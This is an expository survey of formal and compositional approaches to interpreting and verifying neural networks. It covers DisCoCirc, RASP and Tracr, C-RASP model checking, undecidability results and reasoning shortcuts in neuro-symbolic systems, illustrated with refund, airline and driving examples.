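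A designer can build the equations in, for example by reserving part of each wire for a location and having "follows" copy it from one wire to the other. Training can also reward the model for approximately satisfying them, or researchers can look for equations that a trained model already satisfies. Building the equations in guarantees that they hold, but only for one reading of "follows". If the next sentence is "Bob goes to the garden", a box that copied the location once leaves Alice in the kitchen, whereas a reader who thinks she is still following Bob would place her in the garden.

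When equations are approximate, errors can add up and later boxes can magnify them, so bounding the total error requires a limit on that magnification. Suppose each of ten boxes in a row is within ε of the box that the equations describe. If no box increases the distance between two inputs, the total error is at most 10ε. If each box can at most double that distance, the bound is 1,023ε, which may be too large to determine the answer.

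Such proofs also need the right kind of composition. Suppose a bank finds that its model describes an employed homeowner as "reliable" and grants loans to people described as "reliable". Tull and colleagues point out that, for a typical black-box model, these findings do not guarantee that it will grant a loan to an employed homeowner, because its response to the full application need not be based on its answer about reliability.

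It does follow, approximately, in a recurrent network, which reads one word at a time and keeps what it has read in a single state. If "employed homeowner" and "reliable" leave the network in nearly the same state, the rest of the computation starts from nearly the same point.

In 2024, Tull and colleagues called rewrite explanations speculative. For simple rule-based models, these explanations amount to tracing an input through the rules, but nobody had yet shown that they work in practice for richer models.

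### Measuring an explanation

These proofs assume that the parts are labelled correctly. In *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) propose conditions that a set of labels should meet. Their aim is to explain networks that are already trained.

Two routes lead from a part of a model to its explanation. One goes directly from the part's place in the diagram to a human-readable description. The other goes from the part to the function it computes, and from that function to a description. The routes must commute, which means that they end at the same description. Suppose an engineer labels one part of an airline's model "checks for travel insurance", but the function it computes depends only on the cabin class. The label fails this requirement because the two routes lead to different descriptions.

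Taken literally, the condition also requires two parts that compute the same function to have the same description. This prevents misleading distinctions, but it can be too strict. The number 0.5 might represent brightness on one wire and size on another. Tull and colleagues allow for this by attaching interpretations to labelled wires instead of to the numbers alone.

Labels can agree and still be useless, as when every part of a network is correctly labelled "a mathematical function". Gauderis and colleagues therefore add a condition of faithfulness: the description of each part must be enough to reconstruct the function that the part computes, with an error of at most ε. This is stricter than requiring that an explanation predict the model's outputs, because an explanation can get the outputs right and the internal steps wrong. They add that reconstructing every part also recovers the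 behaviour of the whole. This holds when ε is zero, but otherwise the errors can grow from part to part, as they do in approximate rewriting. Faithfulness also depends on the inputs used to measure the error, so an explanation may be faithful on ordinary requests and wrong on unusual ones.

Gauderis and colleagues prefer the shortest faithful explanation. They measure length in bits, adding those needed to represent the diagram and the functions in its boxes to those needed to specify the method for translating the functions into human terms.

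The worked example is a small network that takes 64 input features and identifies an animal and its colour. Each learned number requires 8 bits, and each box or wire requires 16.

| Way of dividing the network | Boxes and wires | Learned numbers | Representation cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One large box | 3 | 256 | 2,096 bits |
| Animal and colour parts that share an input | 10 | 208 | 1,824 bits |
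| Separate animal and colour parts | 9 | 200 | 1,744 bits |

Moving from the second division to the third saves 80 bits of representation and keeps the network's behaviour the same. Under the parsimony criterion, such a change shortens the total description or leaves its length unchanged exactly when it saves at least as many bits in representation as it adds in interpretation. The third division is therefore no worse if its parts take at most 80 more bits to explain. Gauderis and colleagues expect the explanation to take no more bits than before, because the new division separates the two tasks.

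The criterion follows from defining the total as a sum. A stronger result guarantees that compression always helps, but it assumes that bits are counted so that a representation with fewer bits is never harder to interpret. Gauderis and colleagues support this assumption with the conjecture that people can understand most of an intelligent system's important behaviour, and with practical cases in which compressed models were readable. They acknowledge that compression can produce parts that are harder to interpret. Their formal results do not depend on the conjecture, but the guarantee does depend on how bits are counted. Whether a given code tracks what people find easy to understand is an empirical question, and the code in the worked example was not chosen to do so.

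The total is also only an upper bound on the length of the shortest explanation of the whole model. If neither the behaviour nor the method of translating it into human terms changes, the explanation of the whole doesn't change either. Compression makes that explanation easier to derive from the parts, which is still useful to someone who has to check the parts one by one.

### Beliefs and idioms

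DisCoCat and DisCoCirc assume that language is compositional, meaning that the structure of an expression and the meanings of its parts determine the meaning of the whole. The usual argument for this is that people understand sentences they have never encountered. The assumption can be tested, because it implies that replacing a part with another of the same meaning leaves the meaning of the whole unchanged. Sentences that report what people believe seem to violate this.

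In a pregroup, "believes" can have the type n^r s s^l, which needs a noun on its left and a sentence on its right, as in "Mary believes grass is green". If the sentence space S has one dimension, with 1 for true and 0 for false, the score of this sentence is the value of "grass is green" multiplied by a number that depends on "Mary" and "believes". "Grass is green" and "water contains hydrogen" both have the value 1, so "Mary believes water contains hydrogen" must get the same score. In this model, if Mary believes one truth, she believes every truth, and she can never believe anything false.

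A larger sentence space solves this case by giving the two sentences different vectors, but the problem remains for synonyms. If Mary doesn't know the word "ophthalmologist", she can believe she has seen an eye doctor without believing she has seen an ophthalmologist. A model that gives both terms the same vector cannot represent this. In DisCoCirc, a verb such as "believes" is a box with a hole for the reported sentence. Its result can depend on the process the sentence represents but not on the wording, so two wordings of the same process remain interchangeable.

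Rewriting has the same limitation, since an equation between two pieces of a diagram applies wherever they occur, including inside a belief. An airline's assistant would need to avoid this because the policy allows a cancellation if the airline cancelled a flight, and a passenger who believes it did may be wrong.

Idioms cause a different difficulty. "Alice kicked the bucket" can mean that she died, which does not follow from the usual meanings of "kicked" and "bucket". A learned table for "kicked" could include a large entry for death whenever the object is a bucket. But if "pail" has nearly the same vector as "bucket", "Alice kicked the pail" would also nearly mean that she died. The usual remedy is to treat "kicked the bucket" as one long word with the type n^r s, the same as "died".

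The sentence then has two analyses, and something outside the grammar has to choose between them. The remedy also does not suit every idiom. People say "she pulled strings", but also "she pulled a few strings" and "strings were pulled", so "pulled strings" does not behave like a single word.

### The vacuity objection

Making meanings more fine-grained avoids each of these problems. If "eye doctor" and "ophthalmologist" differ slightly in meaning, Mary's beliefs are no longer a counterexample. But if no two expressions share a meaning, the assumption is trivially true.

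Compositionality requires the meaning of an expression to depend only on the meanings of its parts and how they are arranged. Without limits on the combining rules or on what counts as a meaning, this requirement excludes almost nothing. Suppose someone assigns meanings to phrases at random, so that "red hat" means 7 and "red shoe" means Tuesday. If the meaning of every expression also includes its spelling, no two expressions have the same meaning, and a combining rule can look up "red" and "hat" in a table and return 7. The random assignment then counts as compositional, and the same method works for almost any other assignment. However, the rule cannot interpret a new phrase if the table has no entry for it.

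The worked example is vacuous in this way. With only Alice and Bob, there are four possible sentences about who likes whom, including those in which someone likes themselves. The matrix has four entries, so it can reproduce any four scores. More generally, if every noun has its own axis, a verb's matrix can reproduce any set of scores.

But DisCoCat does fix its combination rule in advance, and the rule becomes restrictive once there are more nouns than dimensions. Given Carol's vector and the matrix, "Carol likes Bob" must score 0.6. If Carol dislikes Bob, the model is wrong unless someone changes the vectors or the matrix, which generally changes other scores too. Ten nouns in two dimensions form 100 sentences with one verb, but the model has only 24 adjustable numbers, two for each noun and four for the verb, so it cannot produce most sets of 100 scores. The claim that meaning composes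 in this way could therefore be false, and researchers can test it on combinations that the model has not seen.

Defenders of compositional models can also reply that they do not need the assumption to hold for all of English. They can choose a restricted fragment, with a fixed list of words and constructions, and state the rules before looking at any data. The published models already work like this. The 2010 paper covers positive and negative sentences with a transitive verb. Tull and colleagues describe a version of DisCoCirc with seven types of word besides nouns, and note that a practical application would need more. A designer can leave out belief reports, list the permitted idioms as single words, and give every remaining construction a rule simple enough that data could show it to be wrong.

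This reply answers the vacuity objection, because a fixed and simple rule excludes most assignments of meaning. It is strongest for artificial languages. In the toy refund grammar, for example, the order number and the amount fully determine what a command means because the grammar's designer defined commands that way.

The guarantees apply only to text in the fragment, and customers do not write in it, so a parser or a language model has to translate their messages first. If the translator is a learned model, it is another opaque component. Suppose a passenger writes "I think the airline cancelled my flight" and the translator records "the airline cancelled the flight". Even if every later step follows the rules exactly, the passenger gets a refund that the policy does not entitle them to.

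## What can be proved about transformers written as programs

DisCoCat and DisCoCirc fix how the meanings of words combine, but usually leave the meanings themselves to training. A designer can specify a transformer more completely by writing the desired behaviour as a program and compiling it into weights.

### RASP and its compiler

*Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) introduced RASP, a language for such programs. A RASP program works on sequences with one entry per input position, starting with the tokens and their position numbers. Elementwise operations change each entry separately, as the small network in a transformer layer does. Two other operations, `select` and `aggregate`, move information between positions, as attention does. `select` applies a yes-or-no test to every pair of positions to determine which positions each one reads from. `aggregate` then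 averages the values at those positions.

This program computes, at each position, the fraction of tokens so far that are "x":

```
is_x = (tokens == "x")
prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

For the input `xacx`, `is_x` is 1, 0, 0, 1. The selector makes each position read from itself and every earlier position, so the averages of `is_x` are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2.

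RASP has no loops whose length depends on the input, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers. A program therefore gives an upper limit on how many layers and attention heads a task needs. Weiss and colleagues trained transformers of the predicted sizes, and most reached at least 99.5% accuracy. With one fewer layer, average accuracy at reversing a sequence fell from 99.9% to 23.1%. Average accuracy at sorting fell only from 99.8% to 99.0%, apparently because the smaller network had learned a different method, counting how often each possible token occurs. A RASP program thus shows one way a transformer can do a task, which may not be the way a trained transformer does it.

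Weiss and colleagues did not compile programs all the way to weights. Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), in *Tracr*, presented a compiler that does. It works in six steps:

1. Draw a graph of the program's operations.
2. List the values that each operation can produce.
3. Translate each operation into an attention head or a small network.
4. Assign these blocks to layers.
5. Give every variable its own dimensions in the transformer's vectors.
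6. Fill in the weight matrices.

The compiled version of the program above uses vectors with 14 entries. Twelve hold the input, one holds `is_x` and one holds `frac_prevs`, so a reader can follow the calculation layer by layer.

The network only approximates the program, and only for a fixed vocabulary and maximum length, which step 2 requires. Softmax gives every position some attention, so a compiled head divides its attention nearly equally among the selected positions and gives the others almost none. RASP programs also return definite answers, whereas a language model must output probabilities for the next token. Lindner and colleagues think it unlikely that anyone will ever compile a full language model with Tracr. They built it to test interpretability tools on networks whose workings are already known.

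### Counting brackets in C-RASP

C-RASP is a more restricted language, built around counting, and researchers can prove how it relates to transformers. *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs* (Jiang, Hague and colleagues, 2026) defines a C-RASP program as a list of rules evaluated at every position of a string. Each rule gives either a number or a truth value. The expression #φ is the number of positions, up to and including the current one, at which φ is true. The program accepts a string if its last rule is true at the last position.

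Four rules recognise balanced brackets:

- opens = #`[`
- closes = #`]`
- V = (opens < closes)
- D = (#V = 0) and (opens = closes)

V marks a violation, which is a point where more brackets have closed than opened. On the string `[]][` the rules give:

| Position | Symbol | opens | closes | V | #V | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `[` | 1 | 0 | false | 0 | false |
| 2 | `]` | 1 | 1 | false | 0 | true |
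| 3 | `]` | 1 | 2 | true | 1 | false |
| 4 | `[` | 2 | 2 | false | 1 | false |

The counts end equal at 2 and 2, but the violation at position 3 keeps #V at 1, so the program rejects the string.

*A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2024) proves that, under an idealised learning procedure, a transformer that learns a task from short inputs will also handle longer ones if the task has a C-RASP program. According to Lin and Barcelo's *The Role of Logic and Automata in Understanding Transformers* (2025), it is an open question whether C-RASP covers every task on which transformers generalise in this way.

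Some simple tasks have no C-RASP program, including parity (deciding whether a symbol occurs an even number of times) and flip-flop (deciding whether the most recent symbol of interest was a particular one). A shop's rule "refund only if the customer's latest decision was to approve" requires solving the flip-flop task. If each message is an approval, a withdrawal or something else, a C-RASP program can count the approvals and withdrawals, but it cannot determine which came last in a conversation of unlimited length. The proof methods for C-RASP therefore cannot cover this rule. Transformers also have trouble learning such tasks.

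Jiang and colleagues trained transformers on strings of up to 50 symbols. On parity, which has no C-RASP program, accuracy was 85.1% at those lengths and 54.2% on strings of 101 to 150 symbols. On majority, which asks which of two symbols is more common and has a C-RASP program, accuracy was 100% and 97.7%. But having a C-RASP program did not guarantee success. For strings made of a block of a's, then b's, then a's, then b's, which also have a C-RASP program, accuracy was only 66.4% at the training lengths and 49.9% on the longest strings.

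These limits apply to transformers that answer directly. Lin and Barcelo note that a transformer can, in theory, carry out any computation if it first writes out intermediate steps. Such a model could solve parity by keeping a running tally, but proofs about C-RASP would not cover it.

### Checking and finding programs automatically

Jiang and colleagues built the first automatic checker for C-RASP. It translates a program into Lustre, a language for control software in which every variable is a stream of values. Each count becomes a running total that increases by 1 at each step where its condition holds. Kind2, a model checker for Lustre, then tries to prove that a property holds at every step of every possible input. If it finds an input that breaks the property, it returns it as a counterexample.

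The tool checks inclusion by running two programs on the same string and using Kind2 to try to prove that the second accepts whenever the first does. If the second program defines the target language, a successful proof shows that the first is sound in the sense used for constrainers. Equivalence requires the two programs to agree on every string. A successful proof of either property covers strings of every length.

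The same tool can search for a program that fits labelled examples. It starts with a program that has a fixed number of rules and repeatedly changes one of them. Each candidate gets a penalty of 1,000 for every misclassified example, plus smaller penalties for size and unused rules. The search always keeps a change that lowers the total penalty. It sometimes keeps one that raises it, though less often as the search goes on, which helps it move past programs that no single change would improve.

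Jiang and colleagues searched for C-RASP programs to solve 18 tasks, using 1,000 examples per task and a limit of 300 seconds. On 13 tasks, the search found a program that classified all the training and test examples correctly. The program it found for balanced brackets was right on 99.5% of the test strings. For parity and three other languages outside C-RASP, the search found no program that got more than about 83% of the training examples right.

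Combining the search with Kind2 gives stronger results. In one experiment, the tool received a correct program and searched for a smaller equivalent. Whenever Kind2 found a string on which the two programs gave different outputs, the tool added it to the examples and searched again. This succeeded on 15 of the 18 tasks. The balanced-brackets task took 21 rounds and about 70 seconds, and the resulting program was provably correct on every string.

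In another experiment, the tool received labelled examples and a partial specification, and succeeded on 11 tasks. Here the proof shows only that the learned program never accepts a string outside the partial specification. The program could still be wrong on strings within the specification that the examples do not cover.

The proofs also depend on the reference program being the intended one. For the paper's Tomita 4 task, for example, the appendix describes the language as the strings with no "a" followed by an odd run of b's, an odd run of a's and then a "b", which allows `aaa` and forbids `abab`. The program printed beneath this description rejects any string with three a's in a row, so it rejects `aaa` and accepts `abab`. Kind2 could prove that another program is equivalent to this one, but it could not detect this mismatch.

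### What no checker can decide

*Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, 2026) proves that no algorithm can decide, for every C-RASP program, whether the program accepts at least one string. The proof encodes equations as programs. The number of times each letter occurs in a string is the value of a variable, and the program accepts the string only if these values solve the equations. An algorithm that could decide whether any C-RASP program accepts a string could therefore also decide whether any such equations have a solution in whole numbers, and mathematicians have known since 1970 that no algorithm can do this for all equations.

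Any checker for C-RASP will therefore fail to give an answer for some programs, however long it runs, but it can still succeed on many useful ones, as Kind2 did.

The result also limits what training data can guarantee. Suppose a learner knows that the target has a C-RASP program of at most a given size, and sees every correctly labelled string up to some length. Yang and colleagues proved that no computable formula gives a length that is always enough to identify the target, even for programs in which counts are nested only two deep.

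A weaker fragment of C-RASP matches transformers that, like real ones, use a fixed number of bits for all their calculations. For this fragment, training on strings up to a certain length is enough for generalisation to longer ones, but that length grows exponentially with the size of the program. In the worst case, the training data must include at least one string of exponential length. Transformers seem to do better than this in experiments. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) notes that they generalise to longer inputs rather quickly, and looks for bounds that better predict when they will. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (2026) concludes that full C-RASP is too broad a class for such bounds.

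Checking transformers directly is also undecidable in general. In *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) studied whether a given encoder, a transformer that reads a whole text and returns a verdict, accepts any input. Many safety checks have this form. For example, verifying that an encoder never approves a refund without an order number means showing that no input both lacks an order number and gets approved. For idealised encoders with unlimited input length, no algorithm can decide in every case whether an accepted input exists, even if the number of bits per number grows only logarithmically with the length of the input.

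Real models have a maximum input length and fixed-width numbers, and Sälzer and colleagues proved that either limit makes the problem decidable. A program could in principle try every input up to the maximum length, but with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^470 inputs of 100 tokens. Cleverer methods may do far better on particular models. For fixed-width encoders in general, however, they proved that the problem is, in the worst case, at least as hard as any problem whose solutions a program can check in exponential time.

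### Three meanings of "typed transformer"

Researchers use types for transformers in at least three ways, which give very different guarantees.

Lin and Barcelo call a stack of layers "well-typed" if each layer outputs vectors with the number of entries that the next layer expects. This guarantees that the calculation can run. Any working transformer is well-typed, regardless of how it handles refunds.

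*Transformers Are Efficient Compilers, Provably* (Zhai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces Cybertron, a language for writing proofs with data types. These types describe structured values, such as "either a type error or nothing" for each token of a computer program. A well-typed Cybertron program represents a transformer, so writing one for a task proves that a transformer for that task exists.

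Zhai and colleagues used this to show that transformers can parse code, match names to their definitions and find type errors in a small C-like language. If nesting and type inference have limited depth, the number of weights needs to grow only with the logarithm of the code's length. To find type errors, a recurrent network needs a number of weights proportional to that length. The proof uses a simplified form of attention and shows only that suitable weights exist, not that training would find them or that an existing coding model has them.

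Ito, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Transformers for Circuit Computations*, build types into attention itself. Their transformer evaluates bracketed expressions such as `((1 ∨ 0) ∧ (~0))`, where ∨ is "or", ∧ is "and" and ~ is "not". It applies the same layer repeatedly, and each pass does the following:

1. Count brackets to find the most deeply nested expressions, here `(1 ∨ 0)` and `(~0)`.
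2. Within each of them, use attention to send the values to the operator. The token types determine which tokens can interact.
3. Look up the result in a small table that the layer's feed-forward network implements.
4. Put the result in the operator's place, clear the rest of that expression and leave all other tokens unchanged.

The first pass turns both inner expressions into 1, leaving `(1 ∧ 1)`, and the second pass gives 1. Ito and colleagues proved that, with weights set by hand, each pass removes one level of nesting without changing the value of the whole. By induction, the model evaluates every valid Boolean expression correctly, whatever its length or depth. The Boolean version has only 280 parameters.

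Training the design from random weights on expressions of depth 1 and 2 converged in all ten runs for arithmetic modulo 10, and in nine of ten each for Boolean expressions and ListOps, a benchmark of nested operations on lists of digits. The converged models made no errors on 100 test problems at each depth from 3 to 30, the longest of which had more than 41,000 tokens. Ordinary transformers that reuse one layer scored only 50% to 61% on Boolean expressions of depth 3, where guessing gives 50%. These models had the same bracketed inputs and had learned depths 1 and 2, so the brackets alone do not explain the difference.

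The guarantee holds only for valid, fully bracketed expressions. The proof also assumes that the order of the values within an expression does not matter, because attention adds them up. The construction would need changes to handle subtraction, because it could not distinguish `(5 - 3)` from `(3 - 5)`. As with DisCoCirc, another component would first have to translate a customer's email into the required form.

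### Equations that hold for any weights

The design by Ito and colleagues works because its structure limits what training can change. *Categorical Deep Learning* (Gavranović, Lessard and colleagues, 2024) proposed a general mathematical theory of such limits. The theory uses category theory, the branch of mathematics that functors come from, to describe a network's structure as equations that its parts must satisfy.

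A standard example is equivariance, which requires a layer f to satisfy

f(g·x) = g·f(x)

for every input x and every transformation g of a chosen kind. Changing the input and then applying the layer must give the same result as applying the layer and then making the change. Suppose x is a list of returned items, f assigns each item a refund, and g reorders the list. The equation then guarantees that reordering the items reorders the refunds in the same way, so an item's refund cannot depend on its place in the list. If every item passes through the same function separately, this holds for any weights. The theory also covers recurrent networks, whose structure follows from the way a list grows one item at a time.

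These results guarantee only that a network built in the prescribed way satisfies its equations. They do not guarantee that the refunds are correct, that training will succeed or that the chosen equations capture what the shop wants. For example, a network that refunds every item in full would still be equivariant.

### From a program to a trained network

A proof about a program applies to a trained network only if someone shows that the two match, and agreement on test inputs is not enough to show this. Even a network that starts out as a compiled copy of a program can depart from it. Lindner and colleagues took a Tracr model that sorts numbers and trained a compressed version to use shorter vectors while imitating the original's output at every layer. The compressed model sorted almost perfectly, but the average cosine similarity between its layer outputs and the original's was only about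 0.8 (1 would mean that they pointed in the same direction). The original used a separate dimension for each position that a number could move to, whereas the compressed model seemed to encode the position as a single number, so a proof that relied on the original encoding would no longer apply.

The C-RASP tools do not close this gap, because they find programs directly from examples without training a transformer, and existing translations from transformers to C-RASP work only for certain idealised models. Kind2 can check a network's program only if the designers built the network so that they could extract one. For a task as simple as balanced brackets, a developer could run the verified program instead of a transformer.

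In the design by Ito and colleagues, the gap between the proof and the trained models is small enough to close. The trained models recovered exactly the bracket-counting weights used in the proof, but their attention weights often differed from those in the proof, so it does not automatically cover them. An engineer could run a trained model on all ten innermost Boolean expressions (four with "and", four with "or" and two with "not"). If each run left exactly the right token in the operator's place and nothing in the other places, the induction would extend the result to expressions of every depth. There is no such short list of cases to check for a language model trained on ordinary text.

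## Why obeying a rule does not fix what a model's concepts mean

A common hybrid design, called neuro-symbolic, combines a neural network with fixed logical rules. The network, called the concept extractor, turns an image or text into named concepts such as "red light" and "pedestrian", and the rules turn those concepts into an answer. People can read the rules and prove things about them, so the extractor is the only opaque component.

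*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a car that must stop exactly when there is a red light or a pedestrian. An extractor returns a probability for each concept, and the probability of an answer is the total probability of the concept combinations that lead to it. Suppose the extractor gives "red light" 0.9 and "pedestrian" 0.2, and treats them as independent. The car may go only if both are absent, which has probability 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, so the probability of stopping is 0.92.

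In this version of the design, an answer that contradicts the extracted concepts has probability zero. This guarantee covers only the variables that the designer has named "red light" and "pedestrian". The training data usually contain just the images and the right answers, because labelling every concept is expensive, so training does not force the variable "pedestrian" to represent pedestrians. A network that outputs "red light" for a pedestrian and "pedestrian" for a red light still stops whenever it should. It has learned a reasoning shortcut, which means that it satisfies every rule and label with the wrong concepts.

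The mistake shows when someone reuses the concepts. If an ambulance gets the same extractor and a new rule that lets it ignore red lights in an emergency, it will drive on when there are pedestrians in the road. Similarly, if an airline allows cancellations for business-class tickets and for insured passengers, an extractor trained only on correct decisions could confuse the two conditions, and nobody would notice until the airline dropped one of them.

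### Two bits and an XOR rule

Suppose an extractor reads two handwritten digits, each a 0 or a 1, one at a time. The rule is XOR, which gives 1 if the digits differ and 0 if they match. An extractor that always reads the same digit in the same way has four options: read both digits correctly, swap them, read everything as 0, or read everything as 1. The last two always give the answer 0, so the training labels rule them out. The swap fits every label. Someone might then reuse the extractor with the rule AND, which gives 1 only if both digits are 1:

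| True digits | Swapped reading | XOR, true and swapped | AND, true and swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 0 and 0 | 0 and **1** |
| 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1 and 1 | 0 and 0 |
| 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1 and 1 | 0 and 0 |
| 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0 and 0 | 1 and **0** |

Two of the four AND answers are wrong. More training data for XOR would not help, because the table already contains every possible pair.

If the rule were addition, the swap would show up as a wrong answer, since the extractor would read two zeros as 1 + 1 and answer 2. With XOR it goes unnoticed, because 0, 0 and 1, 1 give the same answer. Marconato and colleagues report a theorem about extractors that process each part of the input separately in the same way. If the rule gives a different answer for each repeated value (0, 0 or 1, 1 or 2, 2 and so on), concept errors go to zero as answer errors do. But concept errors can shrink much more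 slowly. With two digits, the bound on the concept error is proportional to the square root of the answer error, so answers that are 99% right may still come with concept errors of the order of 10%.

### Four conditions

Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, showed how to count the shortcuts. Let g be a true combination of concepts, α(g) the extractor's reading of it, and β the rule that turns concepts into an answer. A mapping α fits the training data if

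β(α(g)) = β(g)

for every combination g that occurs in the data. One such mapping is the intended one, and all the others are shortcuts. How many there are depends on four things:

- **The rules.** The rule 2C₁ + C₂ gives a different answer for each combination of two binary concepts, so it leaves no room for shortcuts. The rule "C₁ or C₂" gives the same answer for three of the four.
- **The training data.** If fewer combinations occur in the data, α has fewer equations to satisfy.
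- **The training objective.** An extra term in the objective can penalise some of the mappings that fit the labels.
- **The extractor's architecture.** A less flexible extractor can represent fewer mappings.

When a model predicts the parity of three bits, each of the two answers comes from four of the eight combinations. An unrestricted extractor can read each combination as any of the four with the same parity, so 4⁸ = 65,536 mappings fit the labels (Marconato, Teso and Passerini, 2023, *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts*). If the same extractor reads each bit separately, only the intended mapping fits, because swapping 0 and 1 in all three places changes the parity. With two bits, the swap leaves the parity unchanged, so the swapped mapping still fits the labels even with this restriction.

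*Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* tested three neuro-symbolic systems, and the results match this calculation. For each system, Marconato and colleagues kept 30 models that fitted the three-bit labels almost perfectly. All of them had learned a shortcut, even though the training data included all eight combinations of bits. No model learned one when it had to process each bit separately. When the task was adding two handwritten digits, processing each digit separately reduced the share of models with shortcuts to zero, from between 82.9% and 100% depending on the system.

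Separate processing was not enough when data were missing. In another test, the models were given only 16 of the 100 possible pairs of digits, with both digits even or both odd. Their F1 scores were between 85 and 99 out of 100 for the sums, but below 1 for the digits themselves. F1 combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of real cases that the model finds.

### A puzzle that should have one solution

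Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026), in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, treat the meanings of a network's outputs as a constraint satisfaction problem, like sudoku. The network's outputs are the empty cells, the concepts are the values that can go in them, and the rules are the constraints. The design is free of shortcuts only if the intended mapping from outputs to concepts is the only one that satisfies all the constraints.

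In one example, four outputs should mean 0, 1, 2 and 3. The constraints are that the first and fourth add up to 3, and so do the second and third. If each value occurs once, eight mappings satisfy both constraints, because either pair can take the values 0 and 3, and each pair can have its values in either order. Labelling the second output as 1 forces the third to be 2 and leaves two mappings, since the first and fourth can still be 0 and 3 or 3 and 0. Labelling either of those outputs as well leaves only the intended mapping.

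The extra solutions here come from symmetries, which are ways of renaming the concepts that leave every constraint satisfied. Swapping 0 and 3 everywhere is one example. Similarly, swapping 0 and 1 still satisfies the XOR rule, and swapping red lights and pedestrians still satisfies the driving rule.

A designer might therefore test whether swapping any two concepts would break the rule. Takemura and colleagues proved that passing this test is necessary for a design to have no shortcuts, but not sufficient. Suppose there are three outputs, and each must be one more than the one before, with 0 following 2. The mappings (0, 1, 2), (1, 2, 0) and (2, 0, 1) all satisfy this rule. Swapping two values never turns one of these mappings into another, but adding 1 to every value does.

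Shortcuts can also merge concepts. In a benchmark called MNIST-Half, a network has to learn the handwritten digits 0 to 4 from four sums: 0 + 0 = 0, 0 + 1 = 1, 2 + 3 = 5 and 2 + 4 = 6. It can satisfy all four by reading both 2 and 4 as 3, and 3 as 2. If the designer requires every digit to have a different value, only the correct reading remains.

Deciding whether a design is free of shortcuts is coNP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case, but the checker by Takemura and colleagues took less than a second on each of eight benchmarks. It found one shortcut for XOR. For each of two driving tasks with 21 outputs, it stopped after reaching its limit of 10,000 shortcuts. They represented the driving tasks with only a few synthetic examples, so the full training data might rule out many of those shortcuts.

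They also tried to remove the shortcuts by fixing the meanings of individual outputs. This took one constraint for XOR. For one of the driving tasks it took 21, which amounts to stating the meaning of every output by hand. Their procedure does not minimise the number of constraints, so fewer might have been enough.

### Rules that a network satisfies without learning

Even if only one mapping fits the rules, training may not find it. Takemura and Inoue (2026), in *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, added the sum 0 + 2 = 2 to MNIST-Half, which leaves the correct reading as the only solution. Accuracy on the digits rose from 41.1% to 97.4% for the NeurASP system, but only to 68.3% for their own method, which reached 99.5% after two more sums. Logic Tensor Networks, a system that turns rules into degrees of truth, stayed at 19.1% throughout.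 Any network that satisfied the original four sums would read at least 0 and 1 correctly and so score about 40% or more, so Logic Tensor Networks failed to fit the rules rather than learning a shortcut.

The wording of the rules also affected what the network learned. NeurASP reached 97.4% when the rules listed the valid pairs of digits one by one, but stayed at 41.1% with an equivalent, more compact set of rules. In constrained decoding, by contrast, rewriting a grammar in an equivalent form cannot change which tokens are allowed.

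A network can also satisfy a rule trivially. An "if … then" rule holds whenever its "if" part is false. Takemura and Inoue removed all the labels for the digit 6 and gave the systems this rule instead: if an image looks like a 9 when turned upside down, then it is a 6. A network that never reports a 9 for the rotated image satisfies the rule without learning anything about 6. They measured the two parts separately on images of 6:

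| System | Rotated image not read as 9 | Original image read as 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic Loss | 100% | 0% |
| DeepProbLog | 93.7% | 0% |
| DeepStochLog | 35.0% | 97.7% |
| Takemura and Inoue's method | 77.7% | 92.3% |

A monitor that counted rule violations would have found none with Semantic Loss. Takemura and Inoue's method reduces the problem but does not solve it, since it recognised only 42.4% of the 6s in a second collection of handwritten digits.

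An airline could run into the same problem if it trained an extractor with the rule "if the passenger has withdrawn consent, send no command". The extractor could satisfy this rule by never reporting a withdrawal.

### When structure moves the opacity

Reasoning shortcuts are the most precise form of the claim that structure only moves the opaque part elsewhere. Suppose an engineer proves that a car always stops when its "pedestrian" variable is true. If that variable responds to red lights, the proof is still correct, but it doesn't show that the car stops for pedestrians. That depends on the extractor that sets the variable, which the proof does not cover.

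A network can obey a rule and still learn unintended meanings for its concepts when it learns them without labels and the rules, data and architecture allow more than one reading. Ordinary software avoids this problem when it reads the concept from a record, as the airline's program does when it checks the insurance field. The record may be wrong, but no learned part assigns the concept's meaning. The problem also doesn't arise when only one reading fits and the network has learned to fit the data, as in the addition of digits with one shared extractor.

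A shortcut can also be harmless. Marconato and colleagues point out in their overview that it doesn't make answers less accurate on data like the training data, or weaken the guarantee that answers follow from the extracted concepts. The shortcut matters when people change the rules, reuse the concepts in another system or rely on the explanation. For example, a car might correctly stop for a pedestrian but record "red light" as the reason, which would mislead anyone who reads the log.

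A model that obeys its rules can still predict actions much better than the concepts behind them. Marconato and colleagues trained DeepProbLog, which guarantees compliance with its rules, to choose among four actions in real driving scenes using 21 concepts. Without concept labels, its F1 score was 71.4 for actions and 39.4 for concepts. With concept labels, the concept score rose to 60.5 but the action score fell to 68.2, so comparing the two versions on actions alone would favour the one with worse concepts.

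### What the remedies cost

Concept labels are the most direct remedy, but an unrestricted extractor can learn the labelled combinations and still misread the rest. For three-bit parity, it needs labels for all eight combinations. With 21 binary concepts there are about two million combinations, although the rules exclude some of them. The extractor needs far fewer labels if it processes each part of the input separately. In the two-bit XOR example, a single labelled digit then rules out the swap.

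Developers can get cheaper labels from a large pretrained model, but the meaning of the concepts then depends on that model, which is also opaque. The 2026 overview cites evidence that such models misidentify even some basic visual concepts.

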